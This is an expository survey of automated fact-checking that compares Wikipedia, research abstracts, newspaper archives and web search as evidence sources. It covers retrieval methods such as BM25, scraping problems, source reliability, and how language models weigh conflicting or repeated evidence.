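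Google gives SAFE far wider coverage than a person's Wikipedia article would, but SAFE reads only snippets. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives two examples of the resulting errors. SAFE marked a true fact unsupported because the snippets lacked context, and repetitive snippets led it to accept the false claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. SAFE sends five queries for each fact, and many of the results were duplicates. The paper's evaluator, BAFE, sends one query, examines the top five results more carefully, and agrees with human annotators more often.

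Two studies seem to disagree about how much the evidence source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search to check answers on 38 LongFact topics. Its counts of supported and unsupported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively, and it concludes that the change hardly matters. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, however, changing the evidence source changed language models' scores more than any of the tested training methods did.

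Both results can be right. Correlation measures whether the answers with the most supported facts under one source also have the most under the other, so it stays high even if Wikipedia supports only half as many facts in every answer. The training methods brought little or no improvement, so even a modest shift in the evidence could outweigh their effect. Wikipedia may therefore be good enough for ranking language models that differ widely, but not for comparing close ones.

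FActScore and SAFE both count a fact as "not supported" whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues looked at 30 unsupported facts in biographies by PerplexityAI, a system that uses web search. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. In seven cases, annotators relied on an omission from the article, such as a film that should have been in an actress's article if she had appeared in it. That inference is reasonable when the article is thorough, but a short article about a little-known person leaves out most of what that person did. VeriScore, another 2024 evaluator that searches the web, has a separate label for facts that the evidence neither supports nor refutes, and Saeed and Razniewski adopted its three labels.

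### Politics, science, recent events and other languages

Political statements are hard to check with any of these sources. With Wikipedia or research abstracts, Stammbach and colleagues' checker abstained on about 94% of the debate statements. With the New York Times it abstained on 61%, but the extra verdicts were mostly wrong. It labelled about 19 of the 48 false statements as supported and none as refuted. The newspaper covered the 2016 election, so a lack of articles can't fully explain these results. Stammbach and colleagues suggest removing quotations from the archive, which would at least stop a candidate's own words from serving as evidence.

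Wikipedia settles far fewer specialised science claims than research abstracts do. Of every 100 SciFact claims, 63 are labelled true or false. The checker got 6 of these right with Wikipedia and 38 with abstracts. Part of the difference may be because the copy of Wikipedia contained only article introductions.

A saved copy of a source can't settle claims about events that happened after it was made. Stammbach and colleagues did not score claims about such events separately, so their results don't show how much accuracy a dated copy loses. *HalluLens* recommends a search engine for checking current information and a fixed source for testing whether a model departs from its training data.

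These experiments also don't measure the language gap, because the claims, the Wikipedia copies and the PubMed abstracts were all in English. A checker built this way can't use a fact that only the local press reported in another language.

### What a larger source costs

A bigger collection contains more of the facts, but it also contains more text that resembles evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues measured the effect by rechecking the same claims against the full collections. For the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, the full collection was the 2017 copy of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. The model stayed the same and still received at most eight passages per claim. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0. The table shows the number of correct verdicts, with the number of claims in brackets.

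| Claims | Small collection | Whole Wikipedia copy |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, true or false (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, "not enough information" (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, true or false (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, "not enough information" (31) | 25 | 8 |

The checker did about as well as before on true and false claims, and nearly all the loss was on claims where it should have abstained. With the whole copy, it made 51 mistakes on those claims, and in 48 of them it gave a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".

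The small collections had made abstaining easy. For 39 of the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", the collections held nothing on the subject, and the checker got 38 right. For the other 26, they held evidence for a related claim, and the checker got only 11 right. The errors seem to come from text that is on the subject but doesn't settle the claim, and a source the size of Wikipedia nearly always has some. The 19-point drop on FEVER therefore reflects both an unusually easy first test and a harder second one.

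Some of the 48 verdicts may be correct, because FEVER's annotators may have missed evidence. They labelled claims against this same copy of Wikipedia and could look beyond the pages they were first shown, but they can't have read all 5.4 million. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the verdicts.

The larger collection made the evidence harder to find. The complete annotated evidence reached the model for 54 of the 66 true or false FEVER claims, down from 65, yet the model got only one fewer claim right. It may have found other evidence or relied on its memory.

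Accuracy on AVeriTeC fell even further, from 65% to 36%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%. The drop is a poor test of the effect of size, however, because the evidence changed from the annotators' answers to raw web pages, and many of the pages the annotators had cited were missing.

The study used only one model for these comparisons, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might be better at judging when to abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues also used the 293 claims while developing their system, which could have raised or lowered the scores. With only 100 FEVER claims, the drop could be anywhere from 10 to 30 points, and the full-collection scores changed by two to five points in a second run with the same settings. The researchers then tested 714 new claims against the whole Wikipedia copy and found similar accuracy, 63% on FEVER and 52% on FEVER 2.0. They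 did not test these claims on a small collection, so the estimate of the drop comes only from the first set.

An earlier experiment with research abstracts found a similar drop in performance. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) tested five systems on 279 SciFact claims and enlarged the collection they searched from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000. The systems had to find the abstracts that support or refute each claim and label them correctly. Their F1 scores fell by 15 to 30 points.

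Two of the systems failed in opposite ways. VerT5erini's precision fell from 64% to 25%, so three quarters of the abstracts it returned were wrong, while its recall fell only from 73% to 67%. MultiVerS kept its precision at 74%, but its recall dropped from 71% to 41%. Wadden and colleagues attribute the difference to training. VerT5erini was trained without irrelevant abstracts and accepted too many, while MultiVerS was trained on 20 for every relevant one and rejected too many.

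Part of the drop may come from incomplete labels. Annotators could not read 500,000 abstracts for every claim, so they read the 732 pairs of claim and abstract that four of the systems were most confident about. They found evidence in 251. Pairs outside the 732 counted as irrelevant unless the original SciFact had already marked them as evidence, so a system loses points for finding a good abstract that nobody has read. When Wadden and colleagues excluded a system's own finds from the labels, the scores of three of the four systems fell by about 15%.

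The larger collection more than doubled the known evidence, from 209 pairs to 460, but half of that evidence concerns just 34 claims, mostly short ones about well-studied subjects. The claim that obesity is partly genetic gained 19 abstracts, while a claim about mice with a particular tumour mutation gained none.

More evidence can also make a claim harder to settle. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting ones. Most of the evidence refutes the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract reports a lower risk of thyroid cancer. A checker that retrieves only that abstract could label the general claim as supported.

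## How does document length change what a checker finds?

The verdict step can read only a small amount of text, so a checker that searches long documents has to discard most of what it retrieves, possibly including the sentence that settles the claim. Stammbach and colleagues measured the average document length in three of their sources. Their checker retrieves five documents and keeps five sentences, and the last two columns of the table follow from those settings.

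| Source | Words per document | Sentences per document | Sentences in five documents | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 102 | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Research abstracts | 178 | 8 | 40 | 12.5% |
| New York Times articles | 1,474 | 70 | 350 | 1.4% |

The checker has to be this selective because its verdict model, RoBERTa, accepts at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), about a quarter of an average New York Times article.

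More candidates also increase the chance of selecting an irrelevant sentence. If the sentence classifier gave a high score to 2% of irrelevant sentences, it would produce on average half a false hit among 25 candidates and seven among 350, enough to fill all five places. Nobody has measured the real rate on newspaper text, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of length because the newspaper also differs from Wikipedia in subject and style.

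Web pages are longer still. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest for which the organisers saved an average of 955 web pages per claim, with 6,095 tokens per page, or about 5.8 million tokens per claim. A model that could read a million tokens at once could fit about a sixth of that. The organisers' baseline checker ranked every sentence against the claim with BM25 and kept the top 100.

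### How BM25 corrects for length

BM25 gives a document d a score for a claim x by adding up a contribution from each word w of the claim:

score(x, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d) × (k1 + 1) / (f(w, d) + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word w occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length in words, and L is the average document length in the collection. The researcher chooses the values of k1 and b, and this b is unrelated to the retrieval function b(x, B).

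IDF, the inverse document frequency, is the part that rewards rare words. With N documents in the collection, n of which contain the word, a common version is

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

In a collection of 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions, a word that occurs in 100 of them has an IDF of 10.9, and one that occurs in a million has an IDF of 1.7.

The rest of the formula handles repetition and length. Each further mention of a word adds less than the one before, and the fraction never exceeds k1 + 1. The setting b controls how strongly length counts, and at b = 0 length has no effect.

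This example uses the common BM25 settings k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, an average length of 500 words, and one claim word that occurs once in each of two texts. The word's IDF is the same for both, so their scores can differ only in the term-frequency fraction, which adjusts for document length.

- 102 words: 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 102/500)) = 2.2 / 1.48 = 1.48
- 1,474 words: 2.2 / (1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 1,474/500)) = 2.2 / 3.95 = 0.56

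The short text scores about 2.7 times as high as the long one. The long text would need seven mentions of the word to score higher.

Correcting for document length helps when a long text mentions the search word only in passing. For the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, a long travel article might list Kauai among a dozen destinations, while a 102-word introduction that contains the name is probably about the island. The correction makes results worse when a long article covers many subjects and settles the claim in one sentence. The Wikipedia sentence on water vapour that annotators marked for Climate-FEVER is number 107 in its article. A search over full articles could easily rank that article below a short text that mentions water vapour once and has no useful information about it.

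L is the average document length in the collection being searched, so the length penalty depends on what else is in the index. In an archive of New York Times articles, a 1,474-word article is average and isn't penalised. Stammbach and colleagues gave each source its own index, so their short Wikipedia introductions were never ranked against long newspaper articles. The problem arises when short and long texts share an index, as saved web pages do. Because L varies between indexes, BM25 scores from separate indexes aren't comparable. The top scores in these experiments had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the verdicts (−0.05).

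### Introductions, abstracts and passages

The simplest way to avoid long documents is to leave out most of their text. On FEVER, a checker can search only Wikipedia introductions without losing evidence, because the dataset's evidence comes from them. Claims from elsewhere may need the rest of the article. Vladika and Matthes do not describe cutting articles to their introductions. In their example, "Can lung cancer screening by computed tomography (CT) also do harm?", the checker found a Wikipedia sentence reporting false-positive rates between 8% and 49%, and correctly returned "supported". Figures like these usually appear in the body of an article.

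A research abstract normally gives a study's main result within a few sentences, but it has little room for subgroups, side effects or weaknesses in the method. Both comparison studies searched only abstracts, so it's unclear how many claims the full papers would have settled.

A checker that uses the full text has to split it into passages and search those. Length then affects ranking less, because the passages are about the same size, but a passage can lose its context. Vladika and Matthes also tested the false claim that heat patches containing capsaicin help with neck pain. BM25 found an abstract that opens by describing a trial of a capsaicin patch for neck pain. The result comes later, in a sentence saying that "the two groups" did not differ significantly on any measure. That sentence doesn't mention capsaicin, patches or pain, so a program that scores it alone is likely to discard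 it. In this case the checker had both sentences and got the verdict right.

Longer passages keep more context but carry more irrelevant text, and checkers divide documents in very different ways. Pavlíček and colleagues used passages of no more than two sentences. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a checker for claims in reports written by AI research agents. It splits documents into blocks of 15 sentences, discards those too dissimilar to the claim and keeps the best five, so its verdict step can read up to 75 sentences. *SEEK* (2026), a method for fact-checking in many languages, starts a new passage where the subject changes, with a small overlap so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context.

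### Finding the right passage among half a million

Splitting documents creates many passages to search. Pavlíček and colleagues split the saved web pages for 100 AVeriTeC claims into 55 million passages, or about 550,000 per claim. Their checker combined BM25 with dense retrieval to pick 40 candidates. A reranker, a slower model that processes the claim and a passage together, then ranked the candidates, and the verdict model received at most eight.

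For 39 of the claims, the saved collection included every web page that the annotators had cited. The 40 candidate passages included text from all the cited pages for only nine of these claims, and the final eight passages did so for only six. The checker may still have had evidence for the other 33, because other pages may hold the same facts. A passage from a cited page may also lack the relevant facts.

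On the Wikipedia claims, where the exact annotated sentences could be traced, adding dense retrieval to BM25 clearly improved the search. The full annotated evidence reached the verdict model for 54 of the 66 FEVER claims, up from 43 with BM25 alone, and for 55 of the 62 FEVER 2.0 claims, up from 43. The verdicts did not improve to match. Accuracy on FEVER was 62% with the combined method and 66% with BM25 alone, a difference within the variation between runs.

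### Reading more text at once

Instead of improving the search, a checker can give the verdict model more text, but older models gained little from this. *Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of selecting sentences from web pages for claims in 25 languages. One method ranked sentences by a mix of shared words and similarity of meaning. With five sentences, it found 10% of those that people had marked as useful, and with 15 it found 53%. Yet the F1 score of the BERT-based verdict model fell from 43.0% to 42.2%. Only about one in eight of the 15 sentences was useful, and the irrelevant text probably cancelled out the benefit of the extra evidence.

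Newer language models can take in far more. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the checker that won the 2025 contest on AVeriTeC claims. It splits the saved pages into passages of up to 2,048 characters, because the model that turns them into lists of numbers accepts only 512 tokens. It then picks ten passages that are similar to the claim but different from each other, and adds the text before and after each one. The verdict model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, can therefore receive about 60,000 characters, or 33 pages of print. That is still only about 0.25% of the 5.8 million tokens saved for an average claim in 2024.

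Ullrich and Drchal's winning system scored 33% on a measure that requires both a correct verdict and adequate evidence, compared with 27% for the runner-up and 20% for the organisers' baseline. They credit the result mainly to their system's use of more context than the baseline, which works sentence by sentence. However, they did not test their system with less context, and they name other possible reasons, including a newer model that may have seen some of the claims in training. On the contest's older score, their system did worse than the baseline, 41% to 50%.

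### Snippets against full pages

Snippets are the extreme case of a short document. In EFact, a set of 10,000 English claims that Hu and colleagues collected, the average snippet has 37 words and the average page behind it has 544. The search engine has in effect already selected the evidence, but it chose the words to help a person decide whether to click the link. Vladika and Matthes found that snippets usually gave the source website's verdict on the claim rather than the evidence for it. Since both comparison studies used only snippets, their Google scores don't show what a checker could do with the full pages.

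Hu and colleagues compared snippets with full pages. Five students who knew the correct labels of 100 claims judged whether the snippets or the full pages contained enough information to reach them. Another five had to work out the labels themselves. The table gives the results, along with the F1 scores of the researchers' own BERT-based checker on two data sets with seven labels each.

| Measure | Snippets | Full pages |
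|---|---|---|
| Enough information, according to people | 46% | 82% |
| Correct labels from people | 40% | 71% |
| F1 of the checker, XFact (25 languages) | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| F1 of the checker, EFact (English) | 38.1 | 44.9 |

Full pages improved people's results by 31 points but the checker's by only five to seven. Full pages contain more of the evidence but also more text unrelated to the claim. The students judged 78% of the pages not directly related to the claim and found irrelevant information in 37% of the snippets. Adding only the six sentences around each snippet brought a simpler version of the checker to 41.7 on XFact, better than any snippet-only result.

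*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested language models that could choose whether to open a page, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. Given the claim "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO five months earlier.

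To compare models fairly, the researchers then gave seven model set-ups the same ten saved search results for each fact, always including a page with the right answer. Answers that relied on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, and the cited page contradicted them 6.4% of the time. When the model cited a page it had opened, these rates were 1.3% and 2.3%.

Part of that gap may come from the models rather than the snippets. The weakest model, qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76% of its searches, compared with only 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b, so weak models account for many of the snippet-only answers. A smaller experiment avoids this problem by giving the same model different evidence. Of 50 outdated claims about athletes, gemma-4-31b accepted 14 when it had to search for evidence, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. It accepted none when the prompt already included the athlete's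 Wikipedia page. For qwen3-8b, the number fell only from 16 to 8, so some models accept an outdated claim even when the prompt contains the correction.

A snippet can often settle simple facts like these, but the error rates would probably be higher for claims that need a comparison of figures or an explanation.

Some checkers now routinely read full pages. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStFact*, say that earlier programs for checking long answers lacked evidence because they relied on one-line snippets. Their program downloads the pages and searches the full text, and it agreed with human judges more often than the existing programs did. It also extracts claims differently and skips the search when the model is already confident, so the improvement can't be attributed to full pages alone. The benchmark *VeriTaS* (2026) gives its models the snippets, plus the full text of the top three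 results where the program can extract it.

### When the page doesn't turn into text

Reading full pages requires scraping, in which a program downloads each page and strips out menus, advertisements and layout. This step can fail without anyone noticing. Hu and colleagues got usable text automatically from 71% of the web pages in their data. Some sites block programs, so the researchers opened those pages by hand, which an automated checker can't do.

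AVeriTeC's organisers used an open-source scraper called Trafilatura. Papelo, a team in the 2024 contest, found that the scraper had failed on at least one of the annotators' own pages for 297 of the 500 development claims. The team used Google Search instead of the saved pages and finished fifth of 21. Dunamu-ML, which came fourth, found that the scraper handled PDFs and videos badly. It added PDF text extraction and YouTube transcripts, and reported that this helped. The gain from transcripts is surprising, because the annotators had left out any claim that needed more than text to check.

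Scraping failures probably also explain some of the missing pages in the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues. The organisers added the annotators' pages to the saved collection, yet at least one cited page was missing for 60 of the 99 claims that cite any (61%). Papelo found almost the same share, 59%, on different claims.

The text that does get through may not be clean, either. The 55 million passages average about 750 per page. Unless the pages for those claims are much longer than the average of 6,095 tokens, each passage can hold only a few words, which suggests menu items, captions and table cells more than prose. When a checker abstains on a claim like this, its log may list the right page as collected even though the extracted text lacks the sentence that mattered.

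## How far can the text from each source be trusted?

A checker can find the right page, extract its text and read it correctly, and still return a wrong verdict because the page is wrong. A "supported" verdict only means some sentence in the source agrees with the claim. The checkers in the main comparisons used every sentence without assessing its reliability, whether it came from a medical review or a personal blog.

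### What a Wikipedia reference guarantees

Under verifiability, Wikipedia's central sourcing rule, editors should add only what a reliable published source already states, so that readers can check it. They must cite a source for quotations, statistics and similar statements in the body of an article. The introduction, or lead, often has no citations because it should contain nothing significant that isn't in the body.

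Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires text to agree with a published source, but in most articles an edit appears at once, without anyone having to check it against the cited source first. Text that does agree with its source can still be false, because an editor who accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake has followed the policy.

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, measured how often Wikipedia's text agrees with its own references. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split the sentences of 1,485 English articles about people into single facts, which gave 48,954 claims from lead sections and 98,531 from article bodies. For each claim, the same model picked up to three sentences of evidence and scored them from −1 (they refute the claim) to 1 (they fully support it). Evidence for a lead claim had to come from the body of the same article,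 and evidence for a body claim from the source its sentence cites.

The article body failed to support 19.3% of the lead claims, and the cited sources failed to support 26.5% of the body claims. These unsupported claims may still be true. Many leads give a date or place of birth that appears nowhere else in the article but may well be right. The researchers tested only sentences that cite a freely accessible web page, but such a sentence may also cite a book that supports the claim. Scraping may also have missed text on some of the pages.

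The scoring is also rough. When pairs of researchers scored 160 body claims by hand, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.54. Adding the model's scores raised it to 0.65, so the model was about as consistent as the researchers.

A more awkward result for automated checkers is that the body sentences supporting 82% of lead claims carry no citation to an outside source. The source may still exist, because editors often put one reference at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. But FEVER's evidence and the Wikipedia copy that Stammbach and colleagues searched contain only article leads, so their checkers read the part of each article that is hardest to trace to a reference.

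A checker could follow the references itself. When Walden and colleagues searched a single cited source for the evidence behind a claim in an article's body, BM25 placed 68% of the sentences marked as evidence in its top five results, and ColBERTv2, a dense method, placed 76%. The articles were biographies, which are probably a favourable case because most of their facts are simple and uncontroversial.

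Language models have since made it easy to write poorly sourced articles. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran detectors of machine-written text on new English articles from August 2024 and found that they flagged more than 5%, at a setting that flagged 1% of older articles. In August 2025 the editors of English Wikipedia agreed that administrators may delete a page without the usual discussion if it plainly came from a language model and nobody had reviewed it. In March 2026 they prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions such as light copy-editing.

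These rules work only when an editor recognises the text. The two main comparisons used Wikipedia copies from 2017 and May 2023, which contain little or no such text, so a copy made today may perform worse than their results suggest.

### Single studies and retracted papers

PubMed has stricter entry requirements than Wikipedia, since most of its abstracts come from peer-reviewed journals, but no editor weighs one paper against the others. Vladika and Matthes think this is why Wikipedia did better on everyday health questions. Wikipedia encourages its editors to cite systematic reviews, while a search of PubMed may return a single study that disagrees with the consensus.

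They support this by counting phrases in the Wikipedia evidence. For the 327 HealthFC claims, it mentioned "systematic review" 89 times and "Cochrane review" 60 times. For the more specialised PubMedQA claims, which are about three times as numerous, the figures were 29 and 11. One claim can account for several mentions, so the phrase "systematic review" appeared in the evidence for at most 27% of the HealthFC claims. The count also leaves out PubMed, which has plenty of reviews.

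The leading example, the vitamin C claim, is weak because the PubMed sentence that misled the checker also came from a Cochrane review.

Medical experts answered no to "Can ginkgo extract relieve the symptoms of tinnitus?" The checker returned "supported" when it used a sentence from a 1998 paper on PubMed, which described ginkgo as a plant extract "used to alleviate" several symptoms, including tinnitus. It returned "refuted" when it used a Wikipedia sentence reporting that systematic reviews had found no evidence of an effect. The 1998 sentence may accurately describe what people take ginkgo for, but it isn't a finding that ginkgo works, and the abstract doesn't show that later reviews found no evidence that it does.

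The reverse also happens. For the false claim that macrolides, a group of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks, PubMed supplied a 2018 review that linked them to a higher risk. Wikipedia supplied a sentence on their chemical structure, yet the checker concluded "supported" from it.

Vladika and Matthes suggest weighting papers by their citations, journal, authors' institutions and date, but they did not test this. PubMed also labels systematic reviews, so a checker could rank those first with little extra work.

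PubMed also keeps the abstracts of retracted papers, though it marks their records and links to the retraction notices. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, is still there with its mark, 16 years after *The Lancet* retracted it. A program that indexes only the text of the abstracts loses the mark. Vladika and Matthes don't mention removing retracted papers from their copy, and their CoVERT claims concern the causes of disease, where a famous retracted paper could lead to wrong verdicts.

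### Search engines look for relevance

A search engine is designed to return pages on the subject of the query, but a page can be entirely on that subject without containing the evidence a checker needs to settle the claim.

The best figures come from a 2019 contest described in *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat! Lab* (Elsayed, Nakov and colleagues, 2021). The organisers sent 59 Arabic test claims to Google and kept up to 50 Arabic pages for each, 2,641 in all. Annotators removed off-topic pages, then judged whether the rest offered valid evidence, such as a named source, a statistic or a quotation. Opinions and statements attributed to unnamed experts did not count. Only 575 pages (22%) passed, about ten of the 45 pages for an average claim.

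Google's order still helped to identify useful pages. A checker that kept the top half of each list would keep 72% of the useful pages, though only 30% of what it kept would be useful. The contestants tried to put the useful pages first, but none of their seven attempts beat Google's order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten, Google scored 0.55 and the best contestant 0.50.

Hasanain and Elsayed (2022) found in *Studying effectiveness of Web search for fact checking* that a commercial search engine's success at finding evidence is only weakly correlated with its success at finding pages on the subject. In preliminary experiments, a ranking model that used linguistic signs of evidence did better than the engine.

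The 2019 contest gives little evidence of how much a better ranking of pages improves the verdicts. Teams checked the claims once without knowing which pages were useful and once with that knowledge, but only one team made a valid entry in the first round. Its F1 was 0.48 in that round and 0.43 in the second, so knowing which pages were useful didn't improve its score.

### When the pages disagree

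Searches on some claims return pages on both sides, and the verdict model has to decide between them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models choose in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages supporting each answer. A language model then answered each question using only one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no". A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

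The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured how the win rates changed. Adding scientific references or adopting a neutral tone left the win rates unchanged or slightly lowered them. Starting a paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised them substantially.

The models' indifference to references is defensible, because a language model had pasted the references in, which doesn't make a paragraph more reliable. The effect of the opening line is worrying, because that line contains no information about aspartame or anything else. The models were from 2023 and saw neither the address nor the date of a page, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would prefer a medical agency to a blog.

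Newer experiments do name the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product, each with an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's once, the probability of the user's answer rose by about 30 points on average, and all 13 models favoured it. Two different users with a copy each moved the probability by 34 points, but two users named above a single copy moved it by only six, so the effect came mostly from repeating the text and hardly from the number of people behind it.

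Repetition can influence a model's answers, which matters for web search because it often returns several sites carrying the same story. Telling models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Further training worked better. In one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, it cut the shift caused by repetition from 46 points to 10 in one of the comparisons. The test was artificial, using tables instead of prose and forcing a choice without reasoning. Identical tables are also much easier for a program to delete than news stories that reword one another.

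Current models can identify the better source, but they differ widely in whether they act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models descriptions of two observers who contradict each other, including how often each had been right before. They asked which observer had the better record and, separately, whose report to accept, then swapped the records. The table covers six of the models. The third column shows how much the choice of report changed, in percentage points, when the records were swapped, and the fourth shows the change when the reports rested on independent evidence.

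| Model | Names the better record (%) | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33 | 55 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 |

No answer is strictly correct here, because an observer with a good record can still be wrong. But Qwen's choice didn't change at all with the observers' records. GPT-6 Sol always accepted the observer with the better record and gave almost no weight to independence, which could mislead it when a dozen sites copy one original. The prompt also stated each observer's record, and web pages don't come with one.

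A source can also look more reliable than it is. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a sample of 2,400. When shown only that message, every model spotted the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the full chat, however, the impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the margin in 29% of its written reasoning, but still relied on the source in about half of those cases. A claim checker that searches research abstracts gives its verdict model similar text, full of confidence intervals and p-values.

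Pradhan and Goley conclude that warnings in the prompt make models doubt all statistics without helping them tell good from bad, but their figures show a slight improvement in two models. When the prompt included a checklist of the exact flaws to look for, the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid statistics fell only from 0.58 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure outright. Claude Opus 4.5 became somewhat less influenced by both, with a larger drop for the impossible ones. The open models, Qwen and OLMo, did not improve. Such a checklist can only cover flaws that are already known.

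### Pages written to mislead

Errors on the web are often accidental, but some publishers post falsehoods on purpose, and search engines and chatbots can pass them on. Networks of pro-Kremlin outlets were deliberately posting falsehoods before generative AI, and at least one such site has since used AI to publish more.

The best-known figures are in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests the leading chatbots with questions built on false claims in the news. The ten chatbots tested repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

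Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to two changes developers had made in between. The chatbots now declined fewer questions and could search the web. Perplexity, which is built around web search, went from rejecting every false claim in 2024 to repeating almost half of them in 2025, according to The Decoder, a news site on AI. Claude was wrong 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%. Those two rates would match three and five wrong answers out of 30, so the ranking of individual chatbots isn't very reliable.

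The audits have other limits. Each uses a fresh set of false claims, only ten of them in January 2026, so part of the drop from 35% to 28% may come from the choice of claims. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to companies that want to avoid bad sources. The audits cover false news claims generally, whether or not anyone planted them to influence AI, but some of the claims do come from organised campaigns. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked the chatbots about a story from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

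*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a more recent test with a better outcome. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put the questions to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse.

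That order is a problem for a checker that reads only search results. A chatbot can compare the results with what it learned in training, whereas the 2020 checker had only the snippets. New falsehoods are the hardest to check, because for the first few days the only pages about a story may be the ones where it originated. Later, the search may return a published fact-check, which helps readers but gives away the answer when the checker is being tested.

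### How an error gets in and out

A false statement can enter any of the four sources, but the route in and the route out differ.

| Source | How it gets in | Who can correct it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Anyone adds it, in most articles without prior review | Any editor who notices | Older copies of the encyclopedia |
| Research archive | A journal publishes it, usually after peer review | The journal, by correction or retraction | The abstract, with a mark on its record |
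| Newspaper archive | A reporter gets it wrong or quotes someone who did | The newspaper, by correction | Copies saved before the correction |
| Web | Anyone puts up a page | The owner of the page, while a search engine can only rank it lower or drop it | Copies on other sites |

Wikipedia is the easiest of the four sources to corrupt and the easiest to repair. A checker that works from a dump misses later repairs, because the dump contains whatever each article said on the day of the copy, including vandalism that an editor removed an hour later. A checker that uses saved research abstracts has to wait for a retraction, which took 12 years for the Wakefield paper, and then for an update to the saved file. Only a live web search picks up a correction as soon as the search engine does, and it picks up new falsehoods just as fast.

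### Filters, ratings and background checks

The simplest remedy is to have the checker search only approved sites or skip those on a blocklist. Wan and colleagues raise the first option for conflicting pages, and Vladika and Matthes suggest university websites and academic publishers as approved sites. Neither group tested this option, and there seems to be no experiment that runs the same checker with and without a list of trusted domains.

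The coverage lost by filtering sources is easier to estimate. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a checker for PolitiFact claims that excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet with words such as "debunk". The filter was meant to keep ready-made verdicts out of the evidence, not to remove untrustworthy sources, but it left 667 claims with no evidence.

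An approved list would exclude far more text. In one version of Wan and colleagues' data on contentious questions, 830 paragraphs come from sites with the five most common domain endings, and only 116 of those come from .gov or .edu sites. A checker restricted to those two endings would lose 86% of the 830 paragraphs, including the Reuters report on aspartame that the researchers use as an example.

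With source ratings, the model still sees the pages, along with a judgment of how trustworthy they are. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports the only direct measurement of whether this helps. When a model judged the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before answering TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. If the score is a plain percentage of the benchmark's 817 questions, the gain is about one question.

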